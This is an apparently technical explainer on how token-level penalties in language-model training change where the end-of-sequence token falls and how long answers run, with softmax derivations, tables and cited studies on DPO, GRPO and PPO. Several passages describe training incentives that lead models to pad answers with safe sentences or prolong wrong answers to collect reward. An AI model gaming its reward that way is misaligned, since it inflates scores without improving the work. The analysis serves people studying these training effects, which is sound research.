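# How token-level penalties change when language models stop writing

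## How a language model ends an answer, and what can be penalised

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The answer ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which prints nothing. Developers often make particular tokens less likely, for example to reduce repetition or to keep false names and dates out of answers. Because EOS competes with every other token for probability, this can also change where the answer ends. Stopping too early leaves things out, while stopping too late wastes time and money and may add claims that the model has no knowledge to support.

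### Writing one token at a time

At each step the network takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has about 128,000 of them. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one, and changing one logit changes every probability. The decoding software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the network again.

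The usual way to end this loop is with an end symbol, which the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains using the sentence "she went home". The probability of the sentence is the probability of "she" at the start, times that of "went" after "she", times that of "home" after "she went", times that of the end symbol after "she went home". Without the last factor, the model could not distinguish a finished sentence from the opening of a longer one, such as "she went home early". *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) defines that factor exactly as the probability that the text is complete as it stands, given that it begins this way.

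### Ended answers and cut-off answers

The software that runs a model also limits the number of tokens, and an answer that reaches the limit is cut off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes the label on every response that shows why it stopped. The label is "end_turn" when Claude finished naturally and "max_tokens" when the response hit the developer's limit. Other labels cover a pause to call a tool and a response that filled the model's whole context window, which developers should also treat as truncated.

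Researchers who study stopping also have to distinguish answers that end with an EOS token from truncated ones, because a truncated answer's length is only a lower bound on how far the model would have gone. *Chatter Attack* (2026), a paper on adversarial prompts that lengthen answers, defines length under a limit of B tokens as the step at which the first EOS token appears, or B, whichever is smaller. Studies therefore often report the truncation rate, the share of answers that the limit cut off, next to the average length.

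Truncation can also distort measures of quality. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on a set of mathematics problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The model scored 93.9% when they counted unfinished responses as wrong, and 95.2% when they prompted it to give a final answer in those cases. The 1.3-point gap comes from responses that reached the limit before finishing.

### How training examples teach a model to stop

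A language model learns when to stop from its training texts. Developers put EOS at the end of these texts, and the model learns to predict it as it learns any other token. Dräger (2026) points out in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* that standard training gives EOS no loss term of its own. The loss at each position (the cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

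Brown and colleagues split this loss into two parts. Write p for the probability of stopping at some position, and q for the probability of the correct next token supposing that the text goes on. The model's probability for that token is then (1 − p) × q, and the loss is

−log(1 − p) − log q

Before the final position, the first part of the loss trains the model to continue, and the second trains it to continue with the right word. At the final position, where the stop token is correct, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This trains the model to stop. The original derivation was for the token that closes a reasoning model's thinking, but the algebra is the same for EOS. A training answer of 200 tokens therefore trains the model to continue at 200 positions and to stop at one.

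The balance is right on average because this loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency in the data. If one in five training answers stops at a certain kind of sentence ending, training pushes the stopping probability there towards 0.20. The length of the training texts therefore influences the length of the answers. But models can stop too early or too late even without a penalty. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites two earlier findings that only partly fit the account above. Kulikov and colleagues found in 2021 that translation models gave too much probability to short outputs and stopped prematurely. Yue and colleagues found in 2024 that vision-language models trained on long captions often kept writing after they had covered everything relevant, in part because the probability of EOS had weakened.

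Researchers know less about what happens inside the network. Newman and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained otherwise identical networks with and without EOS and forced all of them to write to the correct length. The networks trained with EOS performed worse on sequences longer than those in training, and their hidden states (the internal numbers from which the network computes its logits) encoded how much the network had written.

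Dräger changed when a network stopped by editing its hidden state. He trained small recurrent networks to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then emit EOS. One type of network kept a count of the steps remaining. When Dräger shifted its hidden state to the one for one copy fewer, the network stopped one copy earlier and produced the whole shortened output correctly in 94.4% of new sequences. A cruder shift, which added the same average change whatever the stored sequence, succeeded in 72.8%. Timing was therefore largely separable from content in these networks. It is not known whether the same holds in a large chat model, which matters here because a penalty on content would leave the stopping point unchanged only if the two were separate.

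### Several stop tokens

Chat models have more than one token that can end an answer. A base model, trained on raw text, learns a token for the end of a document. Training for conversation then wraps each message in a template with its own marker for the end of a turn. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 lists three stop tokens: an end-of-text token, which only base models produce; an end-of-message token, which pauses the model so that other software can run a tool; and an end-of-turn token, which marks a finished reply.

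Other model families follow other conventions. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists one stop token for the base version of Qwen3 and two for the chat version. The base and chat versions of Gemma 3 share two stop tokens, but each version tends to use a different one, which can cause trouble when one model is used to train another.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also have an end-of-thinking token. In the chat template in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), one tag opens the thinking, a second tag closes it, the visible answer follows, and an end-of-turn token ends the turn. In the models that the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the template writes the opening tag when thinking is switched on, and the model can then close the block immediately or extend it. A reasoning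 model therefore has two places to stop, each with its own probability, and a penalty could in principle change one probability without changing the other.

### The stopping probability

The stopping probability h_t is the probability, given the text so far, that the token at position t is a stop token. Where a model has several stop tokens, h_t is the sum of their probabilities. A measurement that picks out only one of them can miss nearly all of it. For a single EOS token, *Chatter Attack* writes it in terms of logits:

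log h_t = z_EOS − log Σ_u exp(z_u)

The first term is the EOS logit, and the second contains the logits of all tokens. A rule that doesn't change the EOS logit can therefore still change h_t through the second term.

The length of an answer follows from these probabilities. The chance of getting past position 1 is 1 − h_1. Given that the answer has got past position 1, the chance of getting past position 2 is 1 − h_2, and so on. The chance that the answer passes position n is the product:

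P(length > n) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

Strictly, h_t depends on what the model has written so far, so two answers to the same prompt will have different values. Du and colleagues average the chance of EOS at step t over all texts that have not ended before that step, weighting each text by its probability. With these averages, the product is exact.

They also used it to find out when a model might never stop. If the stopping probability falls off very fast, as 1/(e^t + 1), the chance of ever ending is only about 0.70, whereas a slow decline, as 1/(t + 1), makes the answer certain to end. Du and colleagues proved that every Transformer of fixed depth, the design behind nearly all current language models, ends with probability 1. This would hold even for a model with a stopping probability of one in a billion at every step, though in practice that model would hit the token limit every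 time.

Suppose that a model can stop only at the end of a sentence, and that the stopping probability there is always h. The chance of going beyond n sentences is (1 − h)^n, and adding these chances up from n = 0 gives an average length of 1/h sentences. Lowering h from 0.20 to 0.10 therefore doubles the average length, from 5 sentences to 10. This requires lowering the EOS logit by only about 0.8 at each sentence end. Raising h by the same ten percentage points, from 0.20 to 0.30, has a smaller effect, shortening the average from 5 sentences to 3.3.

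A token limit hides part of this difference. With a cap of ten sentences on the same two models, the average recorded length rises from about 4.5 sentences to 6.5, far short of double, while the truncation rate rises from 11% to 35%. Real models do not have a constant h, which should be low while an answer is plainly unfinished and high once it is complete. But the arithmetic shows why a change too small to notice at any one position can matter a lot over a whole answer.

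### What can be penalised

A token-level penalty is any rule that lowers the probability of chosen tokens, or of a run of tokens called a span, whereas other methods only score the whole answer. The simplest kind acts during decoding and doesn't change the network. The software lowers the logits of unwanted tokens before the softmax, as repetition penalties do for tokens already used, or rules out a token entirely, for example when the output must be valid code.

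Other penalties change the network itself. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability p of a marked token by minimising −log(1 − p). Gradient ascent makes a marked span less likely by running ordinary training in reverse. As a token becomes less likely, unlikelihood training pushes its logit down less, in proportion to p, while gradient ascent pushes it down more, in proportion to 1 − p. Ordinary training already contains an unlikelihood penalty on stopping, the −log(1 − p) term that Brown and colleagues isolated, which applies wherever a training text continues.

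In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts. It samples an answer, called a rollout, which runs until EOS or the token limit, and a grader or an automatic check gives it a reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define the advantage of a token as the reward to expect after choosing it minus the reward to expect from that point in general. If answers from some point succeed 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time once the model has written a particular date, the date has an advantage of −0.4, and training makes it less likely. In practice the reward is often one score for the whole answer. Under the usual settings the same return then counts at every position, so a bad score bears on the EOS token as much as on the wrong date. A method that marks spans can confine the negative advantage to the date. (Some methods penalise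 length directly, for instance by giving no reward to answers over a limit, but those are meant to move the stop.)

On-policy distillation also starts from rollouts written by the model being trained (the student), but the signal comes from a second model (the teacher), which scores each token. In the version that Yang, Yu and colleagues studied, the score is the teacher's log probability for the token minus the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

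Suppose a model writes that a little-known composer was born in 1931, and the date is false. Any of these methods could mark the date and lower its probability in order to change the answer's claim about the composer. The penalty does not target EOS, which has almost no probability in the middle of a sentence. Why, then, would the penalty change when the model stops, and in which direction?

Penalising a token, such as a wrong date, may also change when the model stops writing. The probability taken from that token has to go to other tokens, and the training update alters weights that also produce the end-of-sequence (EOS) logit at every later sentence end. If the probability of stopping there rises, answers get shorter and may end before they reach facts the model has not learned. If it falls, answers get longer and may continue past the facts the model has learned, where further claims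 are likely to be false. In that case, a penalty on false statements could lead to more of them. Answers can also get longer because hedging lengthens each sentence, even if the stopping probability at sentence ends is unchanged. Telling these causes apart requires measuring that probability before and after the penalty, which few experiments have done for penalties on false spans.

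## Theory: where probability goes when a token is penalised

A penalty takes probability away from one token, and the softmax function determines which other tokens receive it. At the penalised position, the probabilities before the update are enough to calculate whether the end-of-sequence (EOS) token gains or loses probability. The effect at other positions is harder to predict because it depends on the network's internals.

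### One step of the update

Take a single position and suppose that training could move the logits there directly. Call the penalised token a and its probability p_a. The simplest penalty is gradient ascent, which lowers log p_a. Since log p_a equals z_a minus the logarithm of the softmax sum, its slope is 1 − p_a with respect to the token's own logit and −p_k with respect to the logit of any other token k. A small step of size η therefore changes the logits as follows:

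Δz_a = −η(1 − p_a)

Δz_k = +η p_k, for every other token k

Every other logit rises, including that of EOS, and the likeliest token's logit rises most. But a higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because the softmax compares each logit with all the rest. The log probability of a token changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. For EOS this gives, to first order in η:

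Δ log p_EOS = η [ p_EOS + p_a(1 − p_a) − Σ_{k≠a} p_k² ]

The sum runs over all tokens except a, so it includes EOS. The probability of EOS therefore rises only if p_EOS + p_a(1 − p_a) exceeds the sum of squares. The sum of squares is large when one of the other tokens has most of the probability.

Suppose a model is listing a composer's pupils, one to a line, and has just finished a line. It gives 0.60 to a false name, 0.25 to another name, 0.10 to a hedge such as "possibly" and 0.05 to EOS. If training penalises the false name, the left side of the condition is 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.29 and the sum of squares is 0.075, so EOS rises. With η = 1, a large step chosen to make the changes visible, the exact update gives 0.45 for the false name, 0.36 for the other name, 0.12 for the hedge and 0.06 for EOS. The other name gains about three-quarters of the probability that the false name loses.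 The penalty has mostly replaced one guess with another, and the formula does not depend on whether the new guess is true.

Now suppose the penalised token had a probability of only 0.01, while a favourite had 0.90, EOS 0.05 and one other token 0.04. The left side is about 0.06 and the sum of squares about 0.81, so the probability of EOS falls. The same step raises the favourite to 0.96 and lowers EOS to 0.023, because the favourite's logit rises by 0.90 and that of EOS by only 0.05. EOS loses 0.027, which is more than the penalised token had to begin with. If this happened at every sentence end, the average answer would grow from 20 sentences to 44.

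If the penalised token has a probability of at least one half, the probability of EOS cannot fall to first order, because the sum of squares is at most (1 − p_a)², which is then no larger than p_a(1 − p_a). The probability of EOS can fall when the penalised token is unlikely and some other continuation is highly likely.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this shift of probability towards the most likely token the squeezing effect. They analysed a softmax classifier in which training changes only the final layer. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the penalised token and raises that of the most likely other token, whatever the step size. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. They all gain equally if it is uniform and all lose if it is sharply peaked, and these losses tend to be larger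 when the penalised token was already unlikely.

EOS can also be the most likely token. If it had been the token with probability 0.90 in the example above, the same penalty would have raised its probability to 0.96. Penalising an unlikely continuation therefore tends to reinforce whichever outcome was already more likely, continuing the answer or ending it.

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to widen the gap in log probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. In the version they studied, the answers came from a fixed dataset, so the rejected answer was often one the model was very unlikely to write. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer. Almost all became less likely, eventually including the preferred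 answers. Meanwhile, the log probability of the model's most likely token at each position, summed over each answer and then averaged across answers, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.

They then tried a remedy that follows from the theory. Before DPO, they trained the model on both the preferred and the rejected answer, so that the rejected one was no longer unlikely. The squeezing weakened, and after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the new model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a later analysis of models that also take images, likewise traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the measurements are of whole answers, so the fall in EOS probability is still a prediction.

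A penalty on a model's own rollouts should cause squeezing less often, because sampling favours high-probability tokens. A typical target is a false name to which the model gives a probability of 0.60. But a long answer usually contains some unlikely tokens, and a penalty on the whole answer also applies to them.

The fall in the preferred answer's probability during DPO is called likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. The formula for logits alone doesn't explain why "Yes" gained probability.

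Their explanation is geometric. A token's logit is the inner product of the network's hidden state and that token's vector, so an update that moves the hidden state also changes the logits of tokens with related vectors. Razin and colleagues proved that, in this simple setting, a third token gains more the better its vector aligns with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The same reasoning applies to a penalty without a preferred answer. Penalising the false name moves the hidden state away from that name's vector, which also tends to lower the logits of tokens with similar vectors. The other name on the list probably has a similar vector and EOS probably doesn't, so EOS may gain more, and the other name less, than the calculation above suggests.

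### Three penalties, one direction

Gradient ascent is only one way to penalise a token. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) introduced the −log(1 − p) loss to reduce repetition. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) studied reinforcement learning that updates the model only on its wrong answers. Its analysis uses a loss that minimises each sampled token's probability rather than its log probability. The table compares the three methods, omitting the common factor η.

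| Penalty | Quantity minimised | Push down on penalised logit | Push up on another logit k | Push down at p_a = 0.60 | Push down at p_a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p_a | 1 − p_a | p_k | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p_a) | p_a | p_k p_a / (1 − p_a) | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Negative-only reinforcement | p_a | p_a(1 − p_a) | p_k p_a | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the gradient-ascent row by p_a/(1 − p_a) gives the unlikelihood row, and multiplying it by p_a gives the last row. The three penalties therefore push the logits in the same direction and raise EOS under the same condition, differing only in step size. In the example where EOS fell from 0.050 to 0.023 under gradient ascent, unlikelihood training with the same η would lower it only to 0.0496.

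This also reconciles two accounts that seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues argue that negative reinforcement preserves diversity because it raises every unsampled token's logit in proportion to its probability. Ren and Sutherland argue that a negative gradient concentrates probability on the most likely token. Both start from the same equation, in which the most likely token's logit rises most. When that token is far ahead, the others lose probability even though their logits rise. However, the loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse has an extra factor p_a, the penalised token's probability, which makes the update tiny when that token is unlikely. This is also when squeezing is worst.

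That protection is weaker in the algorithms developers commonly use. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to two of these, PPO and GRPO, and discuss clipping, regularisation and advantages. But both algorithms divide the token's new probability by its old one. The two are equal at the start of an update, so the division cancels the factor p_a and restores the gradient-ascent push. For a sampled token with a probability of 0.01, the update then pushes down the logit by 0.99 times the size of the advantage, instead of 0.01 times. Such tokens rarely appear in a rollout, but each one that does has a large effect.

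The three losses also differ when a token is penalised repeatedly. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because log p_a can fall without limit. Under the other two losses, the push shrinks to zero as the token's probability approaches zero.

Developers often combine a penalty with ordinary training on a correct token, which changes the effect on EOS. Welleck and colleagues derived the combined gradient. With equal weight on the two parts, training lowers the logits of tokens that are neither correct nor penalised if the penalised token's probability is below 0.5, and raises them if it is above 0.5. EOS is one of these tokens wherever the training text continues, so when the penalty is mild, the ordinary training outweighs it and the EOS logit falls.

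### Which tokens the penalty covers

The direction also depends on whether the penalty includes EOS. It does when it covers a finished answer and its EOS, but not when it covers only a span inside the answer or an answer that the token limit cut off.

When the penalised span is a date in the middle of a sentence in the answer, EOS has almost no probability to gain or lose there, so the formula predicts no direct effect on stopping. Any effect must come from the model writing a different date, which changes the text that follows, or from changes to weights that the network also uses at sentence ends.

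When a finished answer is penalised, EOS is one of the penalised tokens, so its logit falls by η(1 − p_EOS) at the point where the answer ended. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) state this result in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and sets each answer's advantage to its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer, including EOS, receives that advantage. In a group of eight with two correct answers, the correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

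Their "GRPO Prolixity" theorem concerns a sampled answer that ends in a stop token. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of that token reduces the loss. If it is positive, raising the probability reduces the loss. The proof holds all earlier tokens fixed. For an answer of T tokens with advantage A, the last token then contributes

−(A/T) × (new probability of stopping / old probability of stopping)

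When A is negative, this is a positive multiple of the ratio, so a smaller ratio means a smaller loss. GRPO clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to lower the token's probability further once the ratio has fallen to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2 and an old probability of 0.20, the incentive ends at 0.16 until the model samples new answers. There is no incentive when every answer in the group is wrong, because all the advantages are zero.

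Fatemi and colleagues conclude that a negative advantage is sufficient to encourage longer answers. The proof supports this for the last token, but a ten-sentence answer also passed nine earlier sentence ends where it could have stopped. At each of them, the penalty falls on the token that opened the next sentence, which raises the EOS logit. Suppose 100 equally penalised answers reach the same sentence end, where the stopping probability is 0.20. The 20 that stop each lower the EOS logit by 0.8η, and the 80 that continue each raise it by 0.2η. Both effects total 16η, so they cancel.

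The pushes no longer balance if stopping and continuing lead to wrong answers at different rates, or if the algorithm weights the answers unequally. GRPO weights them unequally when it divides each answer's loss by its length. If the twenty answers that stopped have 100 tokens each and the eighty that continued have 200, the pushes become 0.16η down and 0.08η up, and stopping becomes less likely. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same bias. Each token of a short wrong answer is penalised more, so training favours long answers when accuracy is low and short ones when it is high. According to the paper, the effect is minor in GRPO, where positive and negative contributions roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers.

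Fatemi and colleagues find the length explanation incomplete, because a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. This is true of the answer as a whole, but EOS occurs only once, so its weight does shrink as the answer grows. They also prove a separate theorem for PPO that relates the average loss to length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) attributes longer answers in training on number puzzles to negative updates that lower the probability of EOS, but it infers this explanation from length.

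An answer cut off by the token limit contains no EOS, so at every sentence end the penalty falls on a token that continued the text. A single update can still lower the probability of EOS by squeezing, if the sampled token was unlikely and another continuation was the most likely token. Averaged over the continuations the model would sample, however, the penalty always raises the probability of EOS. This is because the gradients of the log probabilities at a position, weighted by the probabilities, sum to zero. Penalising every continuation in proportion to its probability is therefore the same as rewarding EOS, the only token left out.

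The strength of this implied reward is h/(1 − h), where h is the stopping probability. It is 0.25 at h = 0.20 but about 0.001 at h = 0.001. The push towards stopping is therefore weakest when the model gives stopping a very low probability, as it does when stuck in a repetitive loop. A run with many wrong answers can contain both finished and truncated ones, whose effects on the probability of EOS partly offset each other. The truncation rate helps determine which effect is stronger.

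The same reasoning applies to a penalty on whole false sentences. If the penalty includes the token that opens the sentence, EOS is a plausible alternative at that position. Where the model knows so little that nearly anything it writes next would be false, the penalty would reach nearly every continuation and so favour stopping. A penalty on the false date alone would not do this directly. This prediction about the choice of span assumes that the method marks most of the false sentences.

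### What the derivation leaves out

So far we have assumed that each position's logits change independently, but in a real network all positions share the same weights. Ren and Sutherland write the change in log probability at one position, after an update at another, as a product of three factors. One is the push on the logits calculated above, and another converts changes in logits into changes in log probability. The middle factor is a matrix that measures how strongly the two positions depend on the same weights, and it has no simple formula for a large model.

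If training changed only the final layer, a push on a token's logit at one position would carry over to another in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden states. For answers to the same prompt, this product is usually positive. Razin and colleagues found it positive in over 99% of the comparisons they made between preferred and rejected answers with Llama-3-8B and a common preference dataset. A penalty on EOS at one sentence end would then tend to lower its logit at others. A penalty on a date would have very little effect on stopping, because EOS has almost no probability where the date appears and dates have almost none where a sentence ends.

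But training usually also changes the lower layers, which compute the hidden states that every logit depends on. Dräger's small recurrent networks kept timing largely separate from content, and if large models do the same, the effect on stopping should be small. If they don't, stopping could become more or less likely. We can't work out which from the softmax formula, so we have to measure it at sentence ends. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) defines an influence score that can flag harmful tokens before a GRPO update, but it also relies on a simplified model of the network.

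The derivation also covers only one update. Wang and colleagues tested whether one-step effects persist over a training run. They took answers written by the final model and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether the negative part of each update made those answers more likely. In a method that trains only on unwanted answers, it did so throughout, which suggests that probability kept moving towards the same alternatives. In DPO, they found no clear effect on prompts like those in training, but they did find one late in training on prompts from a related dataset. PPO and GRPO showed no stable effect, and the negative updates mostly offset the positive ones. The one-step formula may therefore be right about each GRPO update and still poorly predict the length of the trained model's answers.

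## Theory: when a penalised model gains by stopping

The softmax calculation gives the direction of a single update, but not where perfect training would end up. To find that, we can treat writing as a series of decisions. At the end of each sentence, the model can stop and keep the reward it has so far, or write another sentence that may be false. In this setting, a penalty on false sentences makes the best answer shorter. Training may still not reach that answer, and some common algorithms push towards longer answers.

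### The best place to stop

Suppose a true sentence earns b, a false one costs c, and the next sentence has probability p of being true. Its expected payoff is pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive only if

p > c/(b + c)

With b = 1 and c = 2, another sentence raises the expected total only if its probability of being true is above 2/3. Suppose the model writes its most reliable sentences first, so that sentence k is false with probability 0.05k. Its expected value is then 1 − 0.15k, which is 0.10 for the sixth sentence and −0.05 for the seventh. The model therefore does best by stopping after six sentences, for an expected total of 2.85. Writing ten would lower that total to 1.75 and raise the expected number of false sentences from 1.05 to 2.75.

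With no penalty at all, the best policy would write 19 sentences, because only the twentieth is certain to be false. Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 would cut the best length from six sentences to three. And if true sentences earn nothing, no sentence can have a positive payoff, so the best policy says nothing. (Some models trained on factuality rewards do collapse to very short answers.)

Looking one sentence ahead is enough here because the chance of a true sentence only falls. More generally, the model should compare the value of stopping now with the value of continuing and stopping later, which is the rule in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026). If a seventh sentence worth −0.05 led to an eighth worth 0.40, the model should write both. *OS-Pruner* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning, continuing only while the expected improvement outweighs the extra tokens.

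A language model's hidden states contain information that could help it follow such a rule. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to predict from these states whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem would turn out correct. Their rule abandons an answer when the predicted probability of a correct answer falls below a chosen threshold. On hard olympiad problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the rule withheld 90% of the answers, 64% of the rest were correct, against 34% for the baseline methods. However, the rule discards unpromising answers instead of ending them at a good point.

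The prediction of shorter answers also assumes that the model has no safe sentences left to write. A sentence such as "Music played an important part in the composer's life" is almost certainly true. If such a sentence earns the full b, the best policy keeps adding more like it until the token limit. If it earns nothing, adding more doesn't change the reward.

In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) report what may be this kind of padding in mathematics. They used a second model to find the first mistake in each wrong answer, then applied the usual penalty only from that point on. Answers averaged 1,506 tokens, compared with 1,279 under ordinary GRPO, and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.7%. When they also gave the correct opening of a wrong answer the same credit as a correct answer, the average length rose to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell to 64.0%. They attribute the extra length to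 an incentive to extend the safe opening before reaching the difficult steps.

A small penalty d for each sentence would discourage padding. It raises the threshold to (c + d)/(b + c), so with d = 0.2 the best policy in the example stops after five sentences instead of six. Many reinforcement-learning setups already include a similar term, the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that this penalty accumulates over tokens and so lowers the reward for longer answers. But Fatemi and colleagues warn that an explicit penalty per step can lead a model to stop before it has solved the problem.

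### Why training may miss the best stopping point

Suppose the seventh sentence contains a false date. The model could have stopped after the sixth sentence, but it picked the opening word of the seventh instead of EOS. Unless the training method also counts the penalty against that opening word, the update won't discourage the model from continuing, even though stopping after six sentences would earn the highest reward.

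An experiment with rewards instead of penalties shows that the placement of a reward can affect answer length. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded each token by the logarithm of its probability under a fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the original one. Almost every token received a non-negative reward, EOS received no distinctive signal, and answers kept getting longer. Zhang and colleagues then moved the reward for the whole answer to the EOS token, which stopped the growth. They attribute the growth to the model collecting more reward by writing more. But by their definitions, the token rewards add up to exactly the reward they later placed on EOS, so the best policy was the same in both versions. The difference more likely arose because the training algorithm credited the rewards to different tokens.

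Detection errors change the stopping point even if credit reaches EOS. Suppose the detector catches half of the false sentences and counts the rest as true. Sentence k then has an expected score of 1 − 0.075k, so the best policy under these scores writes thirteen sentences. Its true expected payoff is −0.65, which is worse than writing nothing.

Detectors can also mark the wrong place. Han and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on 50 wrong solutions. Even with a correct solution to consult, Qwen3-32B located the first mistake within one sentence of the experts' choice only 57% of the time, and it was off by 3.3 sentences on average. A stronger model was within one sentence 80% of the time and off by 1.2 sentences on average. If the mark comes too late, some false sentences are not penalised.

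The stopping rule changes if the score is the average over sentences instead of the total. Another sentence then raises the expected average whenever its own expected score is above the average so far. After a false opening sentence, the average is −2. A second sentence with a 90% chance of being false has an expected score of −1.7, so writing it improves the expected average. After a true opening sentence, the average is 1, and no further sentence can raise it. Under averaging, a model therefore has an incentive to continue after a bad start and to stop after a good one.

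Discounting can also favour delay. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a penalty of 1 that arrives after 1,000 tokens counts as 0.37 at the start of the answer. If the penalty is unavoidable, a longer answer postpones it. Most language-model training uses a discount factor of 1, which removes this incentive, but PPO has a second parameter that can weaken the link between a late penalty and the tokens that led to it.

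### Does PPO favour long wrong answers?

PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward still to come from each point in an answer. Write V(s_t) for the prediction before token t and r_t for the reward at that token. With no discounting, the surprise at token t is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The estimated advantage of a token adds up the surprises from that point on, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

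A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

A common setting is λ = 0.95. Fatemi and colleagues studied an answer of T tokens whose only reward, r, comes at the last token. Let R be r minus the value network's final prediction. This last surprise counts fully at the last token, λ times at the one before, λ² times at the one before that, and so on, giving a total of about R/(1 − λ) in a long answer. The loss is the negative of the average advantage, so for λ below 1 it is proportional to

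−R/(T(1 − λ))

plus an error of order ε/(1 − λ), where ε is the largest change in the value network's prediction from one token to the next. With R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, the main term is 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. The main term is only guaranteed to exceed the error if ε is below |R|/T, which at 1,000 tokens means that the prediction changes by less than 0.0005 per token.

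They tested the idea by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that the model never solved, even with extensive sampling. The reward was always −0.5, so it didn't favour any particular length, and the token limit was 20,000. The loss fell as the answers got longer, which they call direct evidence that minimising the loss makes answers longer. However, the loss formula divides by the answer length T, so the loss would fall whatever made the answers longer.

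The inference from the theorem also has a problem. During an update, the model has already written the answers, so the optimiser can't reduce the loss by making them longer. It can only change the probabilities of the tokens in them. The effect on stopping depends on how the advantage of EOS compares with that of the tokens that continued the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) sets out the standard proof that an advantage shared by every possible next token has no effect on average, however negative it is.

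We can check this inference using the sentence end from the earlier calculation, where the stopping probability is 0.20. Of 100 answers that reach it, 20 stop there, at 100 tokens, and 80 continue to 200. Suppose every answer gets a reward of −0.5 and the value network predicts zero everywhere, so that R = −0.5 and the error term vanishes. With λ = 0.95, EOS has an advantage of −0.5 in the answers that stop there. In the others, the token that continues the text is 100 tokens from the end, so its advantage is −0.5 × 0.95^100, or about −0.003. The table shows the loss for one answer of each length and the combined push on the EOS logit from all 100 answers.

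| λ | Loss divided by length? | Loss at 100 tokens | Loss at 200 tokens | Length with the lower loss | Net push on EOS logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 50 | 100 | Shorter | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither | −0.04η |
| 0.95 | No | 9.9 | 10.0 | Shorter, barely | −7.95η |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.099 | 0.050 | Longer | −0.08η |

Comparing the losses gives the right direction only in the last row, which is the usual setup, so Fatemi and colleagues' prediction is correct there, but for a different reason. When λ is below 1, nearly all of the blame falls on the last few tokens, including EOS, and very little reaches the much earlier choice to continue.

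The push also depends on the value network being wrong. Once it correctly predicts −0.5, R is zero and the push disappears. If it predicts a lower value, R is positive and stopping becomes more likely, even though the reward is negative. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the prediction stays between zero and the true reward, because the network starts near zero and a penalty holds it close to its earlier predictions.

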